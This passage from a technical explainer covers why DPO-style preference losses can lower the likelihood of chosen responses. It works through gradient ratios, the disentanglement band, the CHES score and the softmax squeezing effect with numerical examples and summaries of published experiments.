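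A supervised term added to DPO gains influence during training, because λ stays constant while DPO's push shrinks. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.025, the ratio is 1.5 at h = 0, 1.9 at h = 10 and 3.1 at h = 20. If the gradients kept the values in the example, the log-probabilities would move apart at first and later rise together. Contrastive preference optimisation (Xu and colleagues, 2024; unrelated to the constrained method also abbreviated CPO) drops the reference policy from DPO's loss and adds a supervised term on the chosen response. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, its ratio always exceeds 11.

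SimPO averages over tokens, so its ratio is the number of tokens in the rejected response divided by the number in the chosen one. This helps if responses with more tokens have proportionally longer gradients. In the example, the rejected gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. If the rejected response also has 1.5 times as many tokens, the ratio is 1.5 and the two log-probabilities move apart. If both responses have the same number of tokens, the ratio is 1, as in DPO. The same holds for the version of IPO that averages over tokens.

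**Separate targets.** SPPO gives each response its own target, so its weights depend on how far each log-probability still has to go. Let u_w and u_l be the changes in the two log-probabilities since the reference policy. In the form that Hugging Face's library uses, the ratio is

d_w/d_l = ( 1/(2β) − u_w ) / ( 1/(2β) + u_l ).

At the start this ratio equals 1, as in DPO. If both log-probabilities then fall by 1 at β = 0.1, the ratio rises to 6/4 = 1.5, which in the example is enough to make the chosen response's log-probability start rising. Yuan and colleagues analyse a simpler form without a reference policy, in which the ratio is above 1 from the start.

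### Nine losses on Reddit summaries

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with nine losses on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They started from the publicly released instruction-tuned models, without further supervised fine-tuning, and trained for one epoch with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. DPO's β was 0.1, SLiC's δ was 1, and the supervised terms had λ = 1. They tracked the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries on held-out pairs.

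R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO. The penalty is constant for a given pair, so it leaves the ratio at 1. RRHF applies a hinge to length-averaged log-probabilities and adds a supervised term. DPOP adds a penalty to DPO that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference policy.

| Loss | Ratio d_w/d_l | Chosen log-probability over training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Rose in Mistral 7B, fell in Llama-3 8B |
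| R-DPO | 1 | Fell |
| IPO, averaged over tokens | Rejected length / chosen length | Fell |
| SimPO | Rejected length / chosen length | Fell |
| SPPO | Above 1 once both have fallen | Rose |
| SLiC-HF | 1 + λ below the threshold | Rose |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | Far above 1 | Rose |
| RRHF | Above 1 | Rose |
| DPOP | Above 1 if the chosen response is below its reference value | Rose |

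All five losses designed to raise the ratio increased the chosen response's log-probability. For SLiC-HF, this result reflects the supervised term as much as the hinge. With λ = 1 and δ = 1, the two terms put equal weight on the chosen response while the hinge is active, and only the supervised term remains once it is inactive. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a hinge on the margin is enough by itself to keep the chosen response's log-probability from falling.

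Length averaging did not prevent the fall. SimPO and averaged IPO have an advantage only when the two responses differ greatly in length, and many pairs may not. However, Yuan and colleagues report that IPO's inventors later found that averaging worked better than their original version.

DPO raised the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries in Mistral 7B, especially towards the end of training, but lowered both in Llama-3 8B. The margin between them grew in both models. Yuan and colleagues write that DPO tends to lower both log-probabilities, which fits Llama-3 but not their own plot of the Mistral run. The rise also matters, because a developer who used preference pairs to make unsafe responses rarer would have made them more common.

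Under DPO, entanglement can make both log-probabilities rise or both fall, depending on which gradient is longer. Predicting the outcome for a particular model requires the lengths of the gradients, but the plots for these two models show only the cosines, which lay between about 0.8 and 0.9 during training. At a cosine of 0.85, a ratio of 1 moves the log-probabilities apart only if neither gradient is more than 18% longer than the other. Yuan and colleagues mention that the rejected gradient was often longer, which fits the more common observation that both log-probabilities fall. Both fell in the T5 summarisation experiment, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

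### Lockstep from step to step, and the trend over a run

In these experiments, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities jump up and down together from one measurement to the next, and both may also drift in one direction over the whole run. These two patterns are easy to confuse. Yuan and colleagues saw the log-probabilities move together between measurements under every loss they tested, including SPPO, where the chosen log-probability rose over the run and the rejected one fell.

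The two log-probabilities rise and fall together because their gradients, a and b, are similar, and this would happen without a preference loss. Any change v in the parameters changes the two log-probabilities by about ⟨a, v⟩ and ⟨b, v⟩. If v pointed in a random direction, the correlation between these two changes would equal the cosine between a and b. At a cosine of 0.85, most steps that raise one log-probability therefore raise the other. The log-probabilities in the plots come from held-out pairs, so every jump is a side effect of training on other examples.

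The trend depends on what is left after these jumps cancel out. A small but consistent difference between ‖a‖² and ⟨a, b⟩ can add up over thousands of steps, even if it is invisible in any one of them. Two curves that fluctuate together show only that the responses have similar gradients, so judging whether a loss protects the chosen response requires looking at that response's log-probability over the whole run.

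Some analyses of DPO assume the opposite about gradients. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives each response a single logit and assumes, mainly for simplicity, that the gradients of different logits have similar lengths and are almost orthogonal (their inner products are near zero). If the lengths were exactly equal and the inner products exactly zero, the cosine between the gradients of two log-probabilities could never exceed 0.5, and a step on one pair would always raise the chosen response's log-probability. Neither holds for the Reddit summaries, where the cosines were 0.8 or more and the chosen response's log-probability often fell.

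### How well the condition predicts training

The gradient condition describes one small step from one set of parameters. The gradients change during training, so a pair can move from one case to another. Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO and plotted ‖a‖² − ⟨a, b⟩ and ⟨a, b⟩ − ‖b‖² next to the two log-probabilities. The chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, and its gradient term went from positive to negative. The rejected response's log-probability fell throughout, and its term stayed negative. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although it comes from a single small model.

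Yuan and colleagues report a case in which the condition gave the wrong prediction. They trained GPT-2 to state the sentiment of each tweet in a short sentence, and the chosen response became less likely even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. This admission appears in the 2024 version of their paper but not in the version published at ICLR 2025.

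Curvature could produce an error in this direction. The log of a softmax is concave in the logits, so if training changes only the last layer, where the logits are linear in the parameters, both log-probabilities end up at or below their first-order predictions after any step. A small predicted rise can therefore turn out to be a fall. In a full network, the logits are nonlinear in the parameters, and the error can go either way.

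Another possible reason is that developers train on batches, but the condition applies to one pair at a time. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) writes DPO's gradient at the first step as the difference between the mean chosen gradient and the mean rejected gradient, times a constant. The average chosen log-probability over the training pairs therefore rises on that step only if the inner product of these two means is below the squared length of the mean chosen gradient. This inequality can fail even when every pair satisfies the condition.

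Suppose the model has two parameters and the batch has two pairs. The first pair has a chosen gradient of (1, 0) and a rejected gradient of (0, 2). The second has a chosen gradient of (0, 1) and a rejected gradient of (2, 0). The inner product within each pair is zero, so training on either pair alone would make its chosen response more likely. But across the batch, the mean chosen gradient is (0.5, 0.5) and the mean rejected gradient is (1, 1), so the step is proportional to their difference, (−0.5, −0.5). Both chosen responses become less likely because each one's gradient points in the same direction as the other pair's larger rejected gradient. A real dataset could contain many such conflicts, for example if labellers preferred a cautious answer to one prompt and rejected a similarly worded answer to another.

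The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which changes the inner products that determine how each log-probability moves. A careful test would compute the inner product of the optimiser's actual step with the gradient of each response's log-probability.

### Changing the ratio on purpose

A stronger test of the account is to intervene on the weights and see whether the log-probabilities respond. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, did this after extending the condition. For a positive cosine ρ, they combine the two inequalities into a range for the ratio:

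ρ ‖b‖/‖a‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) ‖b‖/‖a‖.

They call this range the disentanglement band. When the ratio is below the band, both log-probabilities fall, and when it is above, both rise. Inside the band, the chosen response's log-probability rises and the rejected one's falls. In the example with lengths of 2 and 3 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8, as found above. The upper limit is 1/ρ² times the lower one, where ρ is the cosine, so the ratio can vary by a factor of 4 within the band at a cosine of 0.5, but only by a factor of 1.4 at 0.85.

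Chen, Wu and colleagues tracked the band in Pythia models of 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-2.8B, DPO and IPO often fell below the band and lowered the log-probabilities of both responses. Contrastive preference optimisation often reached or crossed the upper limit, and both log-probabilities could rise, as expected from its high ratio. Giving the two responses separate terms in the loss did not always help. DDRO, which has separate terms, also left the band in Pythia-2.8B and did not keep the chosen response's log-probability from falling.

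Their intervention, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that the ratio stays near ‖b‖/‖a‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. The loss and the training data stay the same. To save computation, they estimate the gradient lengths from the output layer or the last trainable adapter and smooth them over recent steps. With calibration, the log-probabilities moved apart more often in models from Pythia-410M to Mistral 7B, usually after a short initial phase. Yuan and colleagues had suggested the same ratio in 2024, as a possible normalised form of preference optimisation. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* has since used calibrated DPO to compare sources of rejected responses.

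Calibration's effect on model quality is less clear. In Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated DPO model scored only 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, so it did no better than guessing. The uncalibrated DDRO model had identical scores on ARC and two other benchmarks, which suggests that both runs had collapsed. Calibration apparently prevented a failed run, but a comparison with a well-tuned DPO run would better show its normal benefit. In Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had not collapsed, calibration raised the average from 44.8 to 45.3.

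Training can also keep the chosen response's log-probability from falling without raising it much. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a run of length-normalised DPO with a supervised term. The rejected response's implicit reward fell to −14.2, while the chosen one's stayed between −0.07 and +0.05. In the step equation, the upward push on the chosen response and the drag from the rejected one almost cancelled out. The study did not include a run without the supervised term, so we can't tell whether the chosen response would have fallen without it.

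Because a response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, a method can also change the inner product itself by reweighting tokens. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) computes the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response, and with the average chosen gradient over the dataset. It takes the larger value and reduces the penalty on tokens where that value is high. Suppose a rejected response has three tokens whose inner products with the chosen gradient are 4, 2 and −1, which add up to 5. With only the within-pair comparison, the formula gives the tokens weights of 0.27, 0.38 and 0.56. The weighted sum is 1.3, so with ‖a‖² = 4 the chosen response's log-probability changes by +2.7 instead of −1.

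In Olmo 3 7B, trained on about 209,000 pairs, this method scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average over 11 benchmarks. The difference grew at small β, where DPO's results deteriorated sharply. However, besides selecting tokens, the weights cut the total push on the rejected response roughly in half, because they lie between 0.27 and 0.73 and a token with an inner product of zero gets 0.5. That alone would double the ratio d_w/d_l. By the same equations, a weight of 0.5 on every rejected token would turn the example's −1 into +1.5.

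## Which pairs make the chosen response less likely

A margin-based loss lowers the chosen response's log-probability when the inner product of the two responses' gradients exceeds the squared norm of the chosen one's. Checking this for every pair in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so it would help developers to be able to recognise risky pairs from the responses themselves. For a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 120, the inner product is a sum of 12,000 terms, one for each pairing of a chosen token with a rejected token. Researchers first tried to explain why this sum is so often large by looking at the words the two responses share, and later by looking at the vectors the network computes for them.

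### Responses that differ in one place

The edit distance between two responses is the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Two worked solutions to a maths problem that differ in a single digit have an edit distance of 1, even if each is 200 tokens long. In 2024, Pal and colleagues, who devised the DPOP loss, attributed the drop in the chosen response's likelihood to pairs with a small edit distance. According to *Unintentional Unalignment*, they showed in controlled settings that DPO can cause this drop on such pairs.

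Yuan and colleagues worked out which tokens lose probability. They took two responses of equal length that differ at only one position. To keep the algebra simple, they replaced the network with adjustable logits at each position, and changing those logits affects both responses. The effect of one DPO step on a token in the chosen response then depends on the token's position relative to the difference. The numbers below leave out the constant C, which is the learning rate times the push.

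**Before the difference**, nothing changes. Both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their gradients are identical and cancel.

**At the difference**, the chosen token becomes more likely. Its log-probability changes by 1 − p_w + p_l, where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the two competing tokens. This is never negative. (Yuan and colleagues print the two probabilities with their signs exchanged, but the conclusion is the same.)

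After the point where the two responses differ, their tokens are the same again, but the model gives them different probabilities because the contexts differ. The theorem uses Pal and colleagues' assumption that each shared token is at least as probable in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and that every other token the model could produce at that position is at most as probable. Under this assumption, each shared token's probability in the chosen response falls or stays the same.

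Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The next shared token has probability 0.8 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one, and the other two tokens split the remainder equally. The chosen response's gradient raises the shared token's logit by only 0.2, because the token's probability is already high. The rejected response's gradient, which the loss subtracts, lowers the logit by 0.4. The net effect is that the shared token's logit falls by 0.2 and the other two logits rise by 0.1 each. To first order, the shared token's log-probability falls by 0.06 in the chosen response and 0.12 in the rejected one, so the margin grows even though both responses become less likely.

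If the two competing tokens are equally probable where the responses differ, the chosen token gains 1. A shared ending of 17 tokens like the one above loses 1.02, which makes the chosen response as a whole less likely.

The result depends on the assumption about the shared ending. If the model assigns that ending a higher probability after the rejected token, the signs reverse and the ending becomes more likely in both responses. The assumption is plausible for a maths solution in which later steps follow from the correct digit, but a preference label does not guarantee it.

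The theorem also suggests that edit distance is a poor predictor of whether the chosen response will become less likely. A pair that differs only in the first token and a pair that differs only in the last token both have an edit distance of 1, but only the first pair has a long shared ending that can lose probability. Even for the second pair, Yuan and colleagues guarantee a rise only for the last token. In a real model, the contexts share parameters, so raising the probability of the chosen final token can also raise it slightly at earlier positions, where that token competes with the ones in the response.

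### Four ways to state a sentiment

Yuan and colleagues tested the theorem in 2024 with GPT-2 small. For each positive or negative tweet, they used the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. They wrote the labels in four formats. The table shows the chosen response for a positive tweet in each format, and the rejected response has "negative" in place of "positive".

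| Format | Chosen response | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Chosen log-probability rose; the cosine between the gradients soon turned negative and stayed there |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Chosen log-probability fell; the cosine was positive |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Chosen log-probability fell further; the cosine was higher |
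| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product; those of identical tokens were much more alike, with cosines close to 1 for some |

The word that distinguishes the two responses thus behaves as a developer would want. The responses overlap in the words around it, and the longer their shared ending, the less likely the chosen response becomes, as the theorem predicts.

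The experiment supports the ranking of the formats better than it supports the gradient condition, which failed to predict that the chosen response would become less likely in the two suffix formats. All the responses in a format share one template, so every pair changes the probabilities of the same few words. The effect may be weaker for responses with more varied wording.

### Likelihood displacement, down to a single token

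The usual name for this phenomenon, likelihood displacement, comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024, published at ICLR 2025) by Razin, Malladi and colleagues. It occurs when training reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The paper also uses the term for an individual pair whose chosen response has become less likely. The average is over each response's total log-probability, so a few long responses with large decreases can outweigh many short ones with small increases. A model can still rank a pair correctly after displacement. In the paper's experiments, the chosen response often remained more probable than the rejected one even after becoming less likely.

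Shared endings cannot fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found it in one-token responses. They used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt asks the model whether it agrees with a statement. They assigned each prompt a chosen and a rejected token from a short list that included Yes, Sure, No and Never. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability at the start of DPO training and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

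| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No with a leading space; several spellings of yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of no; yes and Yeah |
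| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of sure; Maybe, No and Never |

The falls range from 0.21 to 0.96. Razin and colleagues report similar findings with IPO, and with base models that had no supervised fine-tuning.

Displacement is called benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Llama-3's fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is the largest in the table, but the notable gains went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space, which count as separate tokens. Training OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never made the opposite answer, Yes, more likely. In these examples, the similarity in meaning between the two tokens is a better guide to which tokens gain than to how far the chosen token falls. The opposites Yes and No produced both the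 largest fall and one of the smallest.

The experiment also shows that displacement can happen without three causes proposed in 2024. Tajwar and colleagues had attributed it to limited model capacity or to the presence of many training examples, and Rafailov and colleagues, in a separate paper, had attributed it to the supervised fine-tuning stage. The experiment used only one prompt and one token, for which an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity, and the base models had skipped fine-tuning. These factors can still make displacement worse.

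### Two results on single tokens that seem to conflict

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO makes the chosen token more likely when both responses are single tokens, whereas Razin and colleagues observed large falls in its probability. The results differ because different parts of the model can change in the two cases.

A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding h, which the network computes for the context, and the token's unembedding W, which the final layer stores. Yuan and colleagues keep h fixed, train only the unembeddings, and assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens. The gradients of the chosen and rejected tokens' log-probabilities then have an inner product of −‖h‖²/M, and each has a squared length of (M − 1)‖h‖²/M. With M = 5, the inner product is −0.2‖h‖² and each squared length is 0.8‖h‖². By the step equations, the chosen token's log-probability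 rises by ‖h‖² and the rejected token's falls by the same amount, apart from the constant C.

Razin and colleagues prove the same result without the assumption of evenly spread probability: if h cannot change, the chosen token's probability never falls. But ordinary training also changes the layers that produce h. They therefore analyse a model in which h can move too, and treat it as a free parameter instead of the output of a network. Let W̄ be the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities π. The change in the chosen token's log-probability is then proportional to

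⟨W_w − W̄, W_w − W_l⟩ + (1 − π_w + π_l) ‖h‖².

The first term comes from the movement of the hidden embedding and the second from the movement of the unembeddings. Only the first can be negative.

An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how the two effects compete. Suppose "No" has unembedding (2, 1) and probability 0.5, "Never" has (3, 0) and 0.1, and "Yes" has (0, 2) and 0.4. "No" is the chosen token and "Never" is the rejected one.

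If only the hidden embedding moves, it moves in the direction W_w − W_l, which is (−1, 1). No and Never both have large first coordinates, so a step that lowers the score of Never also lowers the score of No. The score of No falls by 2 through the first coordinate and rises by 1 through the second, while the score of Yes, which uses only the second coordinate, rises by 2. If only the unembeddings move, training adds h to the vector for No and subtracts it from the vector for Never, while the vector for Yes doesn't change. The table gives the resulting changes in log-probability, up to a constant.

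| Token | Only the hidden embedding moves | Only the unembeddings move, per unit of ‖h‖² |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | +0.6 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | −1.4 |
| Yes | +2 | −0.4 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2 in both columns, but "No" becomes less likely in the first and more likely in the second. In the first column, "No" can lose probability only because a third token gains it. If the vocabulary contained only "No" and "Never", a larger margin would always make "No" more likely.

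When the unembeddings and the hidden embedding both move, the outcome depends on how far each one moves. The three probabilities in the example imply a hidden embedding of about (1.83, 3.44), with a squared length of 15.2. At equal learning rates, the unembeddings contribute 0.6 × 15.2 = 9.1 to No, which outweighs the −1 from the hidden embedding, so No becomes more likely.

Doubling every unembedding and halving the hidden embedding leaves the logits and probabilities unchanged. But the change in No from updating the hidden embedding quadruples to −4, while the change from updating the unembeddings shrinks to 2.3. No now falls by 1.7, and Yes rises by 6.5. Training on the same pair can therefore raise No in one model and lower it in another, even if the two models start with identical outputs. Freezing the final layer and training only the layers beneath it entirely removes the protective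 effect of the unembedding updates.

Yuan and colleagues' theorem is therefore correct for the model it describes, but it does not show that ordinary training on single-token pairs won't make the chosen token less likely. In their GPT-2 test, the chosen token's probability did rise for single-token pairs. The Persona runs may have differed partly because of their starting point. Supervised fine-tuning had already brought the chosen token's probability to between 0.65 and 0.99 in the examples above, and a token at 0.99 can fall much further than it can rise.

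### The CHES score

In a longer response, the model predicts each token from a different hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues derive an equation for this case, assuming that the two responses differ at the first token. The equation keeps the effect of the unembeddings at that token. It also contains a sum over combinations of tokens, in which each term is the inner product of two hidden embeddings multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2.

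The coefficient is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at the two positions. Each error is a vector with a 1 for the actual token and a 0 for every other token, minus the predicted probabilities. In the shared-ending example, the errors are (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.2, −0.2), so the coefficient is 0.12. For No and Never, which are alternatives in the same context, it is −0.18. When both the coefficient and the inner product of the embeddings are positive, a combination of a chosen token with a rejected one makes the chosen response less likely, and a combination of two chosen tokens makes it more likely.

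Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients are mostly positive for the models and datasets they examined. To get a measure that is simple to compute, they set all of them to 1 and dropped the unembedding terms. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

CHES(y_w, y_l) = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

Here H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with these sums in place of the gradients. Suppose H_w is (3, 1), so its squared length is 10. If H_l is (4, 2), the inner product is 14 and the score is 14 − 10 = 4, which predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. If H_l is (1, 3), the inner product is 6 and the score is −4, which predicts that it will become more likely.

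The score depends on the model as well as the text, so the same pair may be risky for one model and harmless for another. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients.

### Testing the score against edit distance

Razin and colleagues tested CHES in 2024 on two general-purpose preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They ranked each dataset's pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest, the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained the model on each subset separately with DPO, three times on UltraFeedback, and recorded how the average log-probability of the subset's chosen responses changed.

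On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets matched the prediction exactly for every model. The higher a subset's scores, the more likelihood its chosen responses lost, or the less they gained. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses much less likely, while the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

They repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, normalised so that long responses do not automatically count as more different, and the inner product of the last hidden embeddings of the two responses. Neither measure predicted displacement. In almost all the subsets selected with these measures, the chosen responses became more likely on average, and the few decreases in likelihood were small.

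If the chosen response became more likely with most subsets selected on other grounds, then displacement in these short runs came largely from a minority of pairs that CHES identifies. This result fits Yuan and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the two responses are near-copies with a long shared ending. Most pairs in a general-purpose dataset consist of two separately written answers, and small differences in edit distance between such pairs are weak evidence about their gradients.

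### How much of the score is length

The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in the highest-scoring pairs and often shorter in the lowest-scoring pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the hidden embeddings of current models, which mostly point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. The sum in ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ therefore grows with the number of rejected tokens, regardless of their content.

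In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same unit vector, the CHES score depends only on the number of tokens in each response. It equals n(k − n) for a chosen response of n tokens and a rejected one of k tokens. The score is 5,000 if the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 150, and −7,500 if those lengths are swapped.

Two identical responses have a score of zero because H_w and H_l are equal. For the score to be above zero, H_l must extend further in the direction of H_w than H_w itself does, which happens most easily when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one. A high score therefore reflects both similarity and relative length, although Razin and colleagues describe it as a measure of similarity.

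CHES can still predict correctly despite this, because a longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient, which makes a fall in the chosen response's likelihood more likely. But it's unclear how much CHES adds to a simple count of tokens, because the percentile test compared it with two other measures, neither of which was the difference in length.

A length-normalised version of the score uses averages instead of sums:

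⟨h̄_w, h̄_l⟩ − ‖h̄_w‖²,

where h̄_w and h̄_l are the mean hidden embeddings of the two responses. In the extreme case above it is zero for both pairs. If the two means have equal length, it is highest when they coincide, so it comes closer to what one would ordinarily call similarity. Razin and colleagues used this version to filter pairs when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They left open whether such filtering also improves general instruction following.

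CHES also shares the simplifications of the theory behind it. The equation describes the change at one instant of training and treats hidden embeddings as independent parameters, although in a real network they share weights. CHES loses further information by setting every coefficient to 1. In the shared-ending example, the true coefficient is 0.12 for the chosen token with the rejected one and 0.06 for the chosen token with itself. If the two hidden embeddings are nearly the same, the downward push is twice the upward one, but CHES weights them equally and gives a contribution near zero. The score may therefore miss the near-copies that concerned Pal and colleagues.

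### The win rate a response has to beat

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare two win rates for a response. The true win rate is the probability that labellers prefer it to the responses it is paired with in the dataset. The implied win rate is the corresponding probability under the model, calculated by applying σ to the difference between the implicit rewards. Their theorem states that a DPO step makes the response more likely if its true win rate is above the implied one, and less likely if it is below. The size of the change is proportional to the gap between the two rates and to how often the response occurs in the data.

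At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so the implied win rate is 50% for every response. Suppose labellers prefer a mediocre answer to weak alternatives 80% of the time and to strong ones 30% of the time. If the dataset pairs it with the weak alternatives, it becomes more likely from the first step until its implied win rate reaches 80%. If the dataset pairs the same answer with the strong ones, it becomes less likely from the first step.

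Most datasets have only one labelled pair per prompt, so the chosen response has won every comparison it appears in, but its implied win rate is always below 100%. Under the theorem, every chosen response should therefore gain probability on every step. The theorem cannot explain likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely.

The reason is that the theorem leaves out the overlap between gradients. Kim and colleagues' formula for a response's change includes the squared size of its own gradient (‖a‖² in the step equations) but no inner product with the gradient of any other response (⟨a, b⟩). They also state that responses outside the dataset do not change, which cannot be exactly right. If the chosen response has probability 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, and the chosen log-probability rises by a small amount while the rejected one falls by the same amount, the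 pair's total probability rises, so the other responses must lose probability. The theorem is best read as describing the effect of the labels alone, without the effects that responses have on each other through the network's shared parameters.

Kim and colleagues show the interference in an experiment. One gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly changed the probabilities of most other responses. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it was not in the data. One step on a whole batch of pairs made many of the chosen responses less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to such correlations between responses, which cause an update for one response to change the probabilities of others.

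Kim and colleagues found that the chosen response became more likely after a single training step on one pair. In the Persona runs, which also used one prompt at a time, it became less likely, but those figures are the largest falls over a whole training run.

They also tested whether better chosen responses help. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project and replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own samples, using a reward model to pick the best one for each prompt. The model trained on the new pairs won 52.7% of comparisons against the one trained on the original pairs. A second round of replacement and training raised this to 58.6%. The new responses scored higher with the reward model and were also closer to what the language model would write anyway, so the experiment does not separate the effect of quality from that of on-policy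 data. Win rates also don't show whether the chosen responses became more likely.

### Pressure from other prompts

Razin and colleagues' theory explains more exactly how one pair affects another, at least for single-token responses. For a given prompt, each pair from another prompt changes the chosen token's log-probability in proportion to a coefficient times the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. The coefficient is the sum of two terms. The first is +1 if the other pair has the same chosen token, −1 if it has that token as its rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that the model gives the other pair's rejected token on the original prompt, minus the probability that it gives the other pair's chosen token on that prompt.

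In the three-token example, the chosen token is No, and the probabilities of No, Never and Yes are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the coefficients for three possible labels on another prompt.

| Label on the other prompt | Coefficient for No on the original prompt |
|---|---|
| No over Never | 1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = +0.6 |
| Yes over Never | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Yes over No | −1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 |

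If the prompts have similar hidden embeddings, a label preferring Yes to No on another prompt lowers No's probability on this one. A label preferring Yes to Never also lowers it, even though it doesn't mention No, because it raises the logit of Yes on similar prompts and Yes competes with No. If all the pairs push equally hard and the inner products between embeddings are equal, two pairs that prefer Yes to Never cancel the benefit to No of one pair that prefers No to Never. Enough of them can make No less likely on this prompt even if no label in the dataset ranks No below another answer.

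## Where the lost probability goes and when it does harm

When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain the same total amount, and the preference loss does not depend on which responses gain it. The probability may go to text the model already tended to write, to answers as good as the chosen one, or to answers the developer wanted to suppress.

### The squeezing effect

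Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain part of this movement by how a softmax reacts when training pushes a single output down. Let y be that output and p its probability distribution's values before the step. A step of size k that lowers log p_y changes the logits by

−k(1 − p_y) for y, and +k·p_i for every other token i.

Every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely of these tokens has the largest rise. After normalisation, a token whose logit rose only slightly can lose probability. The table shows this for four tokens, with k = 1, which is much larger than a real training step.

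| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

When training pushes down D, its logit falls by 0.99, and those of A, B and C rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. D's probability falls by only 0.008, but A's rises by 0.103. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not target. Two more such steps raise A to 0.95 and lower B to 0.04. Pushing down A instead makes all three other tokens more likely.

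Ren and Sutherland call the first outcome the squeezing effect. For a classifier in which only the final layer trains, they prove that the output under pressure always loses probability and that the likeliest of the others always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the distribution. For small steps, a first-order expansion shows that another token i gains only if

p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_y.

In the example, the squared probabilities sum to 0.538. Pushing down D sets the threshold at 0.528, and only A is above it, so only A gains probability. Pushing down A makes the threshold negative, so every other token gains. The sum of squares approaches one when a single token holds most of the probability, which is common in a fine-tuned language model. Pushing down an unlikely token then takes probability from almost every token except the top one. The unlikely token's logit also gets nearly the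 largest possible push, because 1 − p_y is close to one.

DPO pushes the chosen response up at the same time. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act in the same context, and the terms proportional to p_i cancel. If B is the chosen token and D the rejected one, only their two logits move. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003, so B's doubles and A's falls. After that token the contexts differ, and the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate where the contexts are dissimilar, but they leave how the two pushes interact to future work.

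### What happened to responses outside the pair

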